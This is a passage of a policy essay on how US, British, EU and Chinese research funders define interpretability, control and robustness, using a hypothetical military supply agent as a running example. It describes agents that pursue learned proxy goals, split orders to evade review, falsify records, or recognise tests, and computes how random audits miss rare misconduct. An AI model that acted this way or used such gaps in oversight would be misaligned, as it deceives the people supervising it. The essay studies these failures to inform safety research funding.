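The fifth challenge, which concerns AI systems that do scientific research, is hard to justify as interpretability. It is about how people can verify results that they are not expert enough to judge. If an AI system proposed a new lubricant for desert generators, a chemist could make it and test whether it works without learning anything about how the system arrived at it. DARPA does ask for explanations and a traceable package of evidence, so the challenge overlaps somewhat with interpretability. But DARPA also says that the challenge seeks to advance AI systems that can plan and carry out research, so a project could qualify under "interpretability" partly by making an AI system more capable.

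### Misalignment as a problem of control

The report's terms for systems with unintended goals all appear in the research area called control. DARPA discusses goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization in the challenge on models that follow intent, and discusses internal misalignment in the challenge on confining agents.

Goal misspecification means that the training objective fails to capture what people want. The supply office would make this mistake if it rewarded the agent for signed orders when it wanted well-supplied units. DARPA describes goal misgeneralization less exactly, as a case in which "a learned capability that works during training fails catastrophically" in a new situation. But Langosco and colleagues' game-playing agent kept its capabilities and pursued the wrong goal. DARPA's wording fits an agent that becomes confused in a new theatre at least as well as one that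 skilfully pursues signatures.

The difference affects which remedies would work. DARPA wants models that recognise the limits of their own competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. A simple version of this rule is to ask whenever

$$pL > c$$

where *p* is the agent's estimate of the chance that its order is wrong, *L* is the cost of a wrong order and *c* is the cost of interrupting an officer. If an interruption costs $20 and a wrong filter order costs $400, the agent should ask when it thinks the chance of error is above 5%. If a wrong ammunition order costs $100,000, it should ask above 0.02%. An agent that was 98% sure would send off the filters and query the ammunition.

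This would help a great deal with a confused agent if the agent's estimates were accurate, but it would do little about an agent that had learned to seek signatures. Such an agent would treat an order as wrong only if the officer wouldn't sign it. In a theatre where officers sign anything under $10,000 unread, it could be almost certain of getting a signature and would never ask. DARPA allows other methods, including new kinds of fine-tuning, and requires tests of whether a model follows the operator's intent. Those tests would have to measure this separately from the model's confidence.

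#### Confining an agent that nobody trusts

The challenge on confinement assumes that training may have failed. It applies "zero trust", a security principle under which nothing gets access merely because it is inside the system. DARPA attributes the lack of trust to internal misalignment, in which the agent's learned goals diverge from the operator's intent, or to unpredictable behaviour on long tasks. This part of AI Forge comes closest to the narrower meaning of AI control.

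The proposed safeguard is a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment that limits what an agent can do and what information can leave. The supply agent might be able to write a draft order but have no way to send one. Approving every action in advance would be slow, so DARPA suggests three ways to reduce the burden:

- Require approval beforehand only for high-stakes actions, such as ammunition orders.
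- Let routine actions go ahead while a monitor reviews them.
- Audit a random sample afterwards.

Random audits catch frequent misconduct much better than rare misconduct. If the agent improperly splits 2% of its orders, an audit of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If it splits 0.1%, the chance is about 5%. The auditor also has to recognise the split order, and by then the goods may have left the warehouse. So the office has to decide in advance which actions are too dangerous to check only by sampling.

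DARPA opens the challenge with a question about "guaranteeing containment" without making the agent less effective. By the end, it asks for the strongest possible evidence of security and accepts trade-offs. The later wording is more realistic, and applicants would be wise to follow it.

The challenge on correcting agents while they work covers misconduct within the sandbox's limits. DARPA's suggestions include overriding the agent's instructions, changing its activations and removing a tool. If a monitor detected a run of orders just under $10,000, it could withdraw the agent's permission to draft orders for that supplier without interrupting its other work. This is hard to do quickly and on partial information without halting a mission over a false alarm.

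DARPA also raises misalignment in the two remaining control challenges. It wants records of where components came from, partly because a flawed model may pass on its faults when it generates training data for another. In the challenge on testing, it warns that capable agents can learn to recognise a test, and asks for evaluations that probe for deception and "goal drift".

DARPA therefore gives misalignment a substantial place in AI Forge, although no area is named "alignment" and none of the robustness challenges covers unintended goals. Marge's launch letter was reposted on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, with an opening note that calls the programme's groundwork a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use (*announcing the next phase of ai forge*).

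### Change without an enemy

Under robustness, ordinary distribution shift appears only in the challenge on systems that keep learning after deployment. DARPA believes the benefits of such systems in war outweigh the risks, but an enemy could gradually poison the new data they learn from. Researchers should therefore find ways to distinguish "benign distribution shift" from data an enemy has inserted.

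In this challenge, benign shift matters mainly as a source of false alarms. Suppose an honest supplier starts listing filters by the carton, and a dishonest one slips in records that inflate demand for his products. A detector that accepted the first change and blocked the second would meet the challenge's requirement, even if the agent then misread the carton size and ordered ten times too many filters.

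Research on how cameras fail in ice fits better under control than under the area with "robustness" in its name, which requires an adversary. Within control, the challenge on models that follow intent calls for predictable behaviour when the task or its context shifts, and the challenge on testing calls for sudden disruptions to the environment. A team studying camera failures could make a case under either, but it would have to describe its work as a way to carry out human intent or to predict an agent's performance.

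A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that attackers, unlike weather, adapt to defences, so the two problems call for different tests. DARPA had also inherited the phrase "adversarial robustness" from the Action Plan. The drawback is that reliability in unfamiliar conditions, which standards bodies usually mean by robustness, is now part of other challenges.

### The second set of challenges

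DARPA promised to update the challenges every six months. By October 2026, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed a second set, with nine challenges in four areas. The new area is AI assurance, which concerns the evidence that justifies trusting a system. In late October, DARPA's programme page still listed only the original three areas.

GovSignals lists a title for each challenge and a guiding question for each area. The last column below shows which earlier challenges the new titles most resemble.

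| Area | New challenge | Closest earlier challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Predict emerging failure | Internal mechanisms; tracing agents |
| Interpretability | Establish causal accountability | Internal mechanisms; long-run failures |
| Control | Enforce authorised bounds | Confining agents |
| Control | Verify steerability as objectives and conditions change | Models that follow intent |
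| Control | Control autonomous research and experimentation | An example within confining agents |
| Robustness | Preserve mission integrity against adaptive adversaries | Attackers who learn by interacting |
| Robustness | Sustain secure and available AI through compromise and disruption | Poisoned data; groups of agents |
| Assurance | Verify scientific outputs of systems that exceed human expertise | Evaluating AI-made science, formerly under interpretability |
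| Assurance | Maintain defensible mission assurance over time | Predictive testing, formerly under control |

Moving the evaluation of science out of interpretability makes the categories clearer. Interpretability now focuses more specifically on whether people can detect a developing failure in time to act, then find its cause and a remedy. This focus is closer to the Action Plan's original argument, which justified the research by the need for predictable systems.

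A method can still predict failures without explaining them. For example, the supply agent's mistakes might usually come after officers start correcting its forms more often. A monitor that tracked those corrections could give a week's warning without revealing the cause. It would seem to meet the first interpretability challenge and contribute nothing to the second. Conversely, a circuits team might be able to explain last month's failure in detail but be unable to predict the next one.

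None of the nine titles mentions explanations for different users, which were a separate challenge in June. They may now be part of the work on accountability, since an officer would struggle to hold anyone to account using an explanation she doesn't understand. Records of where components came from also no longer have their own title.

The control area has expanded to include GovSignals' question about keeping authority over agents as "automated AI capabilities grow". In June, a rogue AI scientist was one example of what a sandbox should be able to contain. Autonomous research is now a separate challenge, which overlaps with the assurance challenge on scientific outputs. Work on stopping an AI system from running a dangerous experiment belongs under control, while work on checking whether the experiment's result is true belongs under assurance.

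Ordinary changes in conditions are slightly more prominent than before. One control title refers to the "conditions" under which a system must remain steerable. The second robustness challenge may also cover such changes, because it refers to "disruption" as well as "compromise". Disruption can be accidental, as when a flood hits a data centre, so a team that studies accidents might now have a case for applying under robustness.

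## How the wording of a plan steers research money

The Action Plan named three research topics in a single recommendation, which DARPA (2026) quotes in a footnote to its AI Forge report. Less than a year later, officials had turned that recommendation into fifteen research challenges. A national plan's wording passes through several groups before a university receives money, and each group can change what a word means.

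### From a word to an award

Suppose two university teams want federal money. The first wants to detect unintended objectives from a model's internals, for example by finding out whether the supply agent is seeking signatures instead of meeting units' needs. The second wants to certify image classifiers. It would prove that no alteration below a stated size can make a warehouse camera mistake a crate of ammunition for a crate of filters. Their chances depend on what officials do at seven stages:

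1. White House staff name a topic in a national plan, often without defining it.
2. The budget and science offices repeat the topic in a memorandum to agencies, reword it or leave it out.
3. An agency asks Congress for money, usually under a much broader heading.
4. A programme manager writes a solicitation that defines the topic.
5. Reviewers score proposals against the published criteria.
6. The agency chooses winners and agrees with each team what it will deliver.
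7. An evaluator decides what to measure, and so what counts as success.

Individual topics are barely visible at the third stage, where NITRD sorts federal computing research into "program component areas" and treats all of AI as one area. A member of Congress who reads the totals for these areas can't tell how much would go to interpretability, let alone to which kind. A programme manager gives the word a precise meaning only when writing the solicitation, usually many months after the budget request.

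The criteria can then favour one meaning over another without any change to the definition. Suppose reviewers score both teams out of ten for scientific merit, fit with the topic and a demonstration under field conditions:

| | Merit | Fit | Demonstration | Total, weighted 40/30/30 | Total, weighted 30/20/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting unintended objectives | 9 | 8 | 3 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Certifying image classifiers | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6.7 | 7.1 |

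The first team wins narrowly under one set of weights and loses clearly under the other. An agency that asks for tools it can use on a mission will probably weight demonstrations heavily, which favours mature methods. Nobody has a realistic demonstration of finding an objective that arose by accident, because no available model is known to contain one.

The meaning of "robustness" can shift again when someone measures the result. In a March 2026 update on its AI work, NIST (2026) says that CAISI tests the "robustness" of frontier models to new attacks aimed at agents, and presents this testing as part of the Action Plan. The certification team works on image classifiers, which are neither frontier models nor agents, so it could win funding for adversarial robustness and have nothing to contribute to the government's own measure of it.

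### Three American texts in eleven months

The White House published three documents between September 2025 and August 2026 that tell agencies which research to favour. The memorandum for fiscal year 2027 lists "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" and "AI adversarial robustness, resilience, and security" among its areas of emphasis. A team working on either topic could quote it in a proposal. Both topics appear under fundamental research, which suits projects that are years away from a product, but the White House doesn't define them or say how much money they should get.

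Ten months later, Kratsios and Vought did not use the words "interpretability" or "robustness" in the memorandum for fiscal year 2028. They mainly want AI to speed up progress in other sciences, through models of natural phenomena, shared datasets and automated laboratories. The centrepiece is the Genesis Mission, which is meant to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

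In the 2028 memorandum, Kratsios and Vought write that the Genesis Mission will avoid "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant", which might worry anyone who hopes for federal money to study AI itself. The sentence describes only that programme and does not order every agency to avoid such subfields. But they also tell agencies that fund AI for scientific discovery to prefer work that industry is unlikely to do on its own, and an official short of money could easily extend that principle to the rest of AI research.

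The principle would probably hurt the first team more. Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay for research on models' internals, so a sceptical official could argue that taxpayers needn't. By contrast, few companies have a commercial reason to prove theorems about tiny changes to photographs. The certification team could also present its work as statistics, probability or uncertainty quantification, which Kratsios and Vought list among their mathematics priorities. The first team would struggle to find an equivalent. Kratsios and Vought do call for research on "the dynamics, estimation, and control of complex systems" in the memorandum, but as a branch of engineering that includes guidance and navigation.

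Both topics returned within a month in a third document, the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026). Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, dates it to 18 August and notes that no administration had issued a strategy with that title since 1995. An appendix lists technologies that are or may become critical to national security. Its twelve subfields under AI and autonomy include "Interpretability and control" and "Adversarial robustness and AI security". The previous list, from February 2024, had instead included technologies for improving AI safety, trust, security and responsible use.

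The strategy's wording is broad enough to cover both teams. It also combines interpretability and control, which AI Forge treats as separate areas, into one subfield, so an agency could claim to have covered that subfield by funding only methods for stopping an agent. The White House again gives no definitions or funding amounts. It asks agencies for "a dedicated focus" on leadership in each critical technology, but it counts all of AI and autonomy as one technology, so an agency could meet that request by funding only drone swarms.

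The White House describes the 2028 memorandum and the strategy as consistent, and they have different purposes: the memorandum sets budget priorities across all of science, while the strategy covers national security. They need not be read as a decision to drop the two topics followed by a reversal. The strategy directs agencies to carry more of the cost of meeting critical security needs when companies have little incentive to invest, and DARPA justifies AI Forge in much the same way. A defence agency could therefore fund either team without contradicting the memorandum, but a civilian agency would have less to cite as justification.

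Inferring the government's intentions from what a plan leaves out is risky. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) reports that a journalist at Nextgov called the omission of models with public weights a huge oversight. But the White House says the subfields it lists under each area are examples, not a complete list, and it promises more detailed plans for individual technologies. The Next Web concludes that the forthcoming AI plan will show whether the omission was deliberate.

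That forthcoming plan is separate from the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which the White House had already promised in the Action Plan, according to AGORA's copy. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, expected the research plan to cover interpretability, control and robustness, and one of its researchers asked for it to include neglected subjects such as interactions among many agents. The White House does not seem to have published it. In late June 2026, NITRD's list of AI documents still began with a June 2025 notice about public comments on the plan. The Wilson Center's review of progress two months later does not discuss it.

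A research plan could define the topics and divide them among agencies, which the other documents have not done. Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden each issued a version of the plan, and ITIF, a technology policy think tank, says in *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025) that it has always reflected the priorities of the administration in office. That is a reason not to expect a neutral definition. ITIF itself recommended favouring research that links the technical design of AI systems to their performance, which would suit a study of reliability better than a search for unintended objectives.

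### Funders that start from other words

Britain's AI Security Institute named its fund, the Alignment Project, after the result it wants, which is AI systems that act as people intend, without harmful side effects. This lets it avoid having to define interpretability or robustness. The institute launched the fund in July 2025 with £15 million, and the total has since grown to £27 million. The institute's research agenda covers how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and how to design systems that would not attempt them.

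The agenda covers interpretability, learning theory, game theory, complexity theory and cognitive science, among other fields. An applicant who studies a model's internals therefore has to explain how the work would contribute to alignment. The first team could do this in a sentence. The certification team would have to argue that proofs about small changes to images will eventually help to bound an agent's behaviour, and reviewers might reasonably doubt that. The institute offered grants of between £50,000 and £1 million, and announced awards to 60 projects in February 2026.

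Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), starts from the idea of a guarantee. Its designers wanted a "gatekeeper", a system that checks what an AI proposes to do before it happens. The gatekeeper needs a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a precise statement of what must not happen and a proof that the risk is acceptably small. In simplified form, it has to show that

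$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{action}, M) \le \varepsilon$$

where *M* is the world model and ε is the largest risk the user will accept. For the supply office, harm might mean that a unit runs out of ammunition within 30 days, and ε might be 0.1%. If the agent proposed an order that raised the risk to 2%, the gatekeeper would block it, whether the agent was confused or seeking signatures.

The certification team would find this work familiar, because it also proves a bound under stated assumptions. But the team's bound limits changes to an image, while the gatekeeper's limits harm in the world, and a correctly labelled crate can still go to the wrong unit. The first team has a larger problem, because a method for discovering an AI's objectives is not essential if the gatekeeper is meant to make an untrusted AI safe to use without anyone knowing them. The weakness of ARIA's approach is the world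 model. If *M* leaves out a road that floods every spring, the ammunition can still fail to arrive even though the proof is valid.

ARIA's early awards followed its wording closely. They include *Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML*, on logic for proving properties of learned components, and *Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI*, on mathematics for combining models of different systems. Both projects are closest to reliability among the five meanings in this field, but their goal is proof rather than measured performance, and neither is meant to explain the internals of a language model.

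The European Union's Horizon Europe research programme offered €15 million in 2024 under the title "Explainable and Robust AI". Applicants had to improve the robustness, performance and reliability of AI systems, including generative ones, and make clear the limits within which a system works. They also had to improve explainability, transparency and accountability. The AI Act uses similar language, requiring high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output.

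The certification team could apply to Horizon with little change, especially if it promised to report when a classifier was outside its proven limits. The first team could argue that internal evidence improves transparency, but it would have to show who could use that evidence and how doing so would make someone accountable. For that, the team would probably need a partner who studies users. A project that produced better on-screen explanations for loan officers would fit the call more easily.

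China's National Natural Science Foundation (NSFC) uses a similar pair of words for a different purpose. Its major research plan on explainable and generalizable AI starts from complaints that deep learning is not robust, cannot be explained and depends too much on data. Researchers are meant to work out the basic principles of machine learning, build new methods from them and apply these to science. Early calls offered about 800,000 yuan (roughly $110,000) over three years for small projects and 3 million yuan over four years for larger ones.

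"Explainable" in the NSFC plan refers mainly to the theory of why neural networks learn and generalise. A mathematician could meet this requirement by proving a theorem about training for every network of a certain type, even if the theorem explained no particular decision. The first team might get support for a general theory of how objectives form in a network, but a tool for auditing one commercial model would be a weaker match. Certification addresses the complaint about robustness, although "generalizable" more naturally refers to handling new tasks and data than to resisting attackers.

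### The same two proposals under each call

The table compares how well each proposal fits the wording, ignoring the quality of the team.

| Document or programme | Detecting unintended objectives | Certifying image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2027 memorandum | Strong: interpretability | Strong: adversarial robustness |
| Fiscal 2028 memorandum | Weak | Possible as mathematics or statistics |
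| 2026 security technology strategy | Strong: interpretability and control | Strong: adversarial robustness |
| AI Forge | Strong, under interpretability or control | Good, if the method suits military systems |
| Alignment Project | Strong | Weak |
| Safeguarded AI | Weak | Partial: similar methods, different guarantee |
| Horizon Europe call | Partial: needs a user for the evidence | Strong |
| NSFC plan | Partial: needs a general theory | Good |

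American strategy documents barely distinguish between the two proposals. Both proposals fit two of the documents, and the third mentions neither topic. The calls that favour one team over the other are the ones in which the funder says what the research should achieve. The same is true of older American programmes. Certification would have suited DARPA's GARD, which had no obvious place for work on unintended objectives, while DARPA's XAI programme would have rejected a study of internals that explained nothing to end users. Either proposal could have qualified for NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, provided the team stated a precise safety guarantee for a whole system.

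The claim that wording decides who gets funded is much more plausible for a solicitation than for a national plan. Even for solicitations, there are three other serious explanations for who gets funded.

### Researchers change their labels

A scientist who needs a grant can describe the same work in different words. NPR reported in 2017 that the number of new NSF grants with "climate change" in the title or summary had fallen by 40% in a year. Some scientists told reporters that they now wrote "extreme weather" or "environmental change" instead. If everyone did this, a new word in a plan would change the titles of projects but have little effect on the research itself.

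Relabelling existing research is easiest when a plan uses a loosely defined term. The certification team could accurately call its work robustness, assurance, trustworthy AI or verified machine learning without changing it. It couldn't credibly claim to detect unintended objectives, because it would then have to deliver a method it doesn't have. The economist Kyle Myers studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for particular topics. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), he found that it took a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to move even slightly away from their existing work.

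Myers's result weakens the relabelling objection, but it also suggests a limit on what wording can achieve. A narrow call mostly draws proposals from people who already do similar work. If an agency asked for ways to detect unintended objectives, it would hear from the existing interpretability groups and perhaps a few researchers in neuroscience or statistics. To bring in many more people, it would probably have to offer more money for longer, or pay to train students.

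MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in official reports, websites and policy documents. The new term covers the same technologies, and existing grants and contracts don't have to change. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) expects the new term to appear in solicitations. Applicants will presumably use it in place of "AI" and propose the same research. But the order also calls for a legal definition of the term, and if Congress adopted one with a different scope, the change would affect more than wording.

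Labels can matter when officials search for them. In February 2025, Senator Ted Cruz published a list of more than 3,400 NSF grants that he said promoted diversity programmes or other left-wing ideas. ProPublica found that the list included a study of how mint plants evolved, apparently because its summary used words such as "diversify". Being on the list did not mean that a grant would end, and NSF cancelled grants for several reasons that spring. But scientists who saw this would have good reason to choose their words carefully, even when the wording had no effect on the research.

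### Programme managers have discretion

A programme manager can read a vague instruction in whatever way suits the programme. Such managers can also have considerable freedom in choosing projects. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that programme directors at ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy projects, often passed over proposals with better average reviewer scores. They were more willing to choose projects on which reviewers disagreed, particularly when at least one reviewer was enthusiastic.

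In late 2025, ARIA dropped a planned £18 million award for the machine learning part of Safeguarded AI and shifted the programme more towards mathematical tools. The programme's name stayed the same, but a team that had prepared to build the machine learning part lost its main opportunity.

Kratsios and Vought want more of this freedom. They ask agencies to give programme officers "genuine discretion" to define technical problems and build a set of projects. They also suggest "golden tickets", which would let a single reviewer recommend an unconventional proposal that a panel might reject. An interpretability team could receive one, although the memorandum doesn't mention interpretability. Other policies restrict this freedom. An order of August 2025, for example, requires political appointees to review new funding announcements and many awards. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump’s new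 science strategy change US research?* (2026) warned that recent White House documents could disrupt how federal money is distributed among scientists, groups and projects.

Managers' discretion is a strong alternative explanation to the claim that the wording of plans steers research money. It is a weaker alternative to the same claim about solicitations, because managers use their discretion largely by writing definitions. DARPA's staff used their judgement when they decided that "robustness" in AI Forge required a thinking adversary, and that definition then limited what everybody else could propose. A manager who wants to fund a study of iced-over cameras can probably find room for it under another heading, but researchers have to guess that this is possible before they spend weeks on an abstract.

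AI Forge also shows that a programme can continue after a memorandum leaves out its topics. DARPA launched it in June 2026, before fiscal year 2027 began, so the money for the launch can't have come from the 2027 memorandum. By October, three months after Kratsios and Vought had left its topics out of their memorandum, GovSignals was listing a second set of challenges. Their memorandum covers budgets that start in October 2027, so any effect of the omission would show up later. A manager who has a running programme, an agency that supports it and a line in the Action Plan may not need the memorandum's support.

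### Congress decides how much there is to share

The third and simplest rival explanation is the size of the overall budget. For fiscal year 2026, the president asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by 57%, to about $3.9 billion, but Congress gave it $8.75 billion. If NSF spent 0.5% of its budget on interpretability, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be about $44 million under the law Congress passed and less than $20 million under the request. To spend $44 million from the smaller budget, NSF would have had to more than double interpretability's share, to 1.1%, while cutting most other fields.

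The wording of a memorandum is unlikely to have an effect that large. The White House acknowledges in its security technology strategy that "Congressional support is essential". The Wilson Center found that in the Action Plan's first year, agencies had more to show on recommendations they could meet by issuing a document than on those that required appropriations, construction or agreements with others.

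Large programmes also draw money and attention towards subjects the plan's phrase doesn't cover. According to Progreso Hispano News' *EE.UU. lanza ambiciosa iniciativa para una nueva era dorada de la ciencia* (2026), the White House announced a $5 billion investment in the Genesis Mission, backed by 15 agencies, and industry promised a further $2.4 billion in computing power and advanced models. The $40 million that the Department of War announced for AI Forge is less than 1% of the government's investment in Genesis, though the two sums may cover different periods. A difference that large could affect whom university departments hire.

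But appropriations don't explain how an agency divides the money it receives. Congress rarely specifies which kind of robustness it is paying for, so two agencies with the same budget can fund entirely different work. With twice the budget, GARD would have funded more research on deliberate attacks, but still not a study of honest suppliers who change their catalogues. For the first team, money matters more in determining whether a call is issued at all. Once one is issued, the team's prospects depend more on its wording.

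It is hard to separate the effects of wording and money by looking at past awards, because officials choose both. They often introduce a new term and a new budget together because someone with influence wants the research. A better test would hold the money constant. An agency could publish two versions of the same call, one for "interpretability" and the other for "methods to detect unintended objectives from a model's internals", and assign them at random to similar universities. It could then classify the proposals by what the teams planned to do, ignoring their titles. Kratsios and Vought ask agencies to study how they fund science and to link applications to later results, so this experiment would fit their memorandum.

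### Whether vague words help

Eric Eisenberg, who studied communication in organisations, argued in 1984 that ambiguous wording lets members who disagree about the details support the same abstract goal, each with their own interpretation of it. He considered this useful because the alternative is often no agreement.

The response to the Action Plan fits his account. ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, welcomed the passage on interpretability because unpredictable systems are dangerous in defence and intelligence work. The Federation of American Scientists called the plan's research agenda ambitious and again asked for federal buyers to favour interpretable systems. IAPS hoped for work that industry neglects. House Science Committee staff could support the same passage as a defence against China. A sentence that committed the money to mechanistic interpretability alone would probably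 have pleased researchers in that field but interested few of these groups.

Vague wording also helps a plan stay relevant as the field changes. In 2024, a careful official who wanted to fund research on models' internals might have specified sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind gave them a lower priority the following year, and a plan written around them would have looked dated before the first awards. Officials planning three to five years ahead have good reason to name a problem and leave the methods open.

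These arguments are strongest for a document that has to win support, and they do little to justify a vague solicitation. Once an agency has the money, it can't satisfy everyone with a vague phrase because it has to choose between the two teams. If it hasn't said what it wants, the reviewers will apply their own interpretations. A security specialist on the panel may mark the first team down for having no attacker, while an interpretability researcher may wonder why the second team never looks inside the model. Vague wording also hurts applicants, especially those at universities without contacts who can tell them what a programme manager wants.

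Vague wording also makes it easy for agencies to claim success. The Wilson Center found that agencies had completed a public administrative step for 7 of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly implemented another 54. It found guidance, solicitations and new programmes, but much less evidence of results. An agency could report progress on "interpretability" by buying software that displays a reason beside every output. A supporter of the plan who had hoped for a way to find hidden objectives in AI systems could object that this was the wrong kind of interpretability, but the plan's wording would not settle the dispute.

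An agency can keep most of the coalition's support and still make clear to applicants what it will fund. The plan can use the broad word, and each solicitation can define it, name some work that falls outside the definition and state what evidence would count as success. NSF did this when it excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better test scores. The agency would also have to report its awards by each meaning of the word, as well as under the broad heading, so that supporters could see which meanings had been funded. Few agencies volunteer to do this, probably because some supporters would find that the research they had in mind had received no money.

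## Which meanings address alignment concerns

An agent that places bad orders may have one of several faults, and a test that finds one fault can miss the others. Four kinds of failure could affect the supply office:

- **Wrongly specified goal:** the office rewards the agent for signed orders, although it wants well-supplied units.
- **Wrongly generalized goal:** the office rewards the right thing, but the agent learns a different aim that earned the same reward in training.
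- **Concealment:** the agent hides what it is doing, for example by falsifying its record of past orders.
- **Misuse:** a clerk gets the agent to order ammunition that he has no right to.

Both goal failures count as misalignment on almost any definition, because the agent pursues something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. They need different fixes, because the office can correct a bad reward by rewarding something else, but the reward in the CoinRun game was already correct.

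Concealment matters mainly to supervisors and auditors, because it makes the other failures harder to find. It can also happen when the agent is aligned with its user. If the clerk tells the agent to leave his order out of the weekly report, an agent that obeys him hides the order from the office.

If a clerk uses an agent to steal ammunition, the agent is misaligned with the office but aligned with the clerk, since it does what he asked. People in the town where the ammunition ends up have little reason to care about the distinction. They also have reason to worry about an agent that is perfectly aligned with the office, since the thief might be the office's commanding officer. Research that meets DARPA's definition of control would protect the person giving the orders more than it protects everyone else.

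### The case against relying on official definitions

The argument that official definitions of interpretability and robustness miss alignment failures runs as follows:

1. Alignment failures arise from what a system has learned to pursue.
2. Most official definitions concern task performance, users' understanding or outside attack.
3. A system can do well on all of those and still have an alignment failure.
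4. So funding under those definitions may leave alignment failures untouched.

The claim about learned aims does not cover misuse, where the harmful aim belongs to a person. It also leaves out the agent's circumstances. An agent that has learned to seek signatures will do little harm in an office where somebody checks every order. A defender of the argument can correctly reply that the agent also learned how to behave when nobody checks, but circumstances still matter because they may be much easier to change than the agent's aims.

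The claim about definitions holds for most official uses of the two words, although DARPA's definition of interpretability also covers a model's internal workings. The claim is less accurate for government research as a whole, because AI Forge includes misalignment under "control" and Britain explicitly funds alignment research.

The CoinRun agent is enough to show that a system can perform well and still have the wrong goal. How often this happens matters more to a funding agency. If capable systems were nearly always honest and obedient, the agency could fund better performance and would not need to fund alignment separately.

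### Whether safety scores follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether tests that researchers call safety tests measure anything other than general ability. For language models, they proceeded in four steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put the scores on a common scale.
2. Find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This is the capability score, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation.
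3. Rank the models by capability score, then rank them by a safety test on which a higher score means safer.
4. Calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. When no models tie, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of the models differ by one place, so ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed rankings give −100%.

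Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. The researchers repeated the analysis for image classifiers, using ImageNet accuracy as the capability score.

| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Knowledge of everyday morality (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
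| Not repeating a user's preferred answer (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Accuracy on naturally difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | 97.9% |
| Accuracy on questions chosen to fool older language models (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| Accuracy on pictures that an attacker has altered (PGD) | −41.8% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

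About half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. A company could raise its score on those tests by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They add that researchers applying for grants have a similar incentive to present capability work as safety work.

The results also differ between meanings of robustness. Accuracy on difficult photographs, a form of reliability, rose almost exactly in step with general accuracy, but resistance to attackers who search for a model's weaknesses did not. An agency that wants its money to make a difference might therefore leave work on difficult photographs to companies, which will probably improve accuracy on them anyway. The study has no comparable results for interpretability or backdoors, because Ren and colleagues left out areas without well-established tests.

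Even a sensible measure can mix safety with ability. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 60% of the time when it says it is 60% sure. The office needs good calibration for the agent to ask for help at the right moments. One common measure, the Brier score, adds a penalty for poor calibration to a penalty for being unsure. In the simplest case, the penalty for being unsure is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the agent is right. Suppose one agent is right about 98% of orders, another is right about 60%, and each accurately reports its chance of being right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their penalties are about 0.02 and 0.24. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a 20.1% correlation.

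Ren and colleagues conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research, which goes further than their evidence. The high correlation for MT-Bench shows that a test of which answers people prefer is a poor test of alignment. But no test in the study was built to detect goals that generalize wrongly, so the results don't rule them out. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that if such cases persist in more capable models, the current tests fail to capture them.

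Later studies suggest that the link between capability and good conduct is weak and depends on which models researchers include. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models use dangerous tools in simulated tasks, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for agents, found that the correlation between capability and misalignment scores had a magnitude of 0.45 among 21 models but only 0.16 after 19 more were added. Models from different companies differed in safety even when they scored similarly on knowledge tests, which suggests that developers' choices affect safety.

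The same audit shows that an easy test can hide differences between models. Half of the 22 models scored for jailbreaks refused every plain request, so the test could not rank those models against each other. When the researchers averaged results over three published jailbreak templates, no model had a perfect score.

Tests that share a label may also measure different things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 tests and finds that those with the same capability label rank models in much the same order, while those with the same safety label often don't. The tests may still be good, since a safety concept can have several parts. But an agency that pays for better "robustness" scores could get quite different research depending on which test its evaluator picks.

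An agency therefore can't assume that a model that performs better will also be better aligned. However, these studies compare many models on short, prepared tests, and the failure that has worried governments most happened during a long test meant to measure something else.

### The Hugging Face incident

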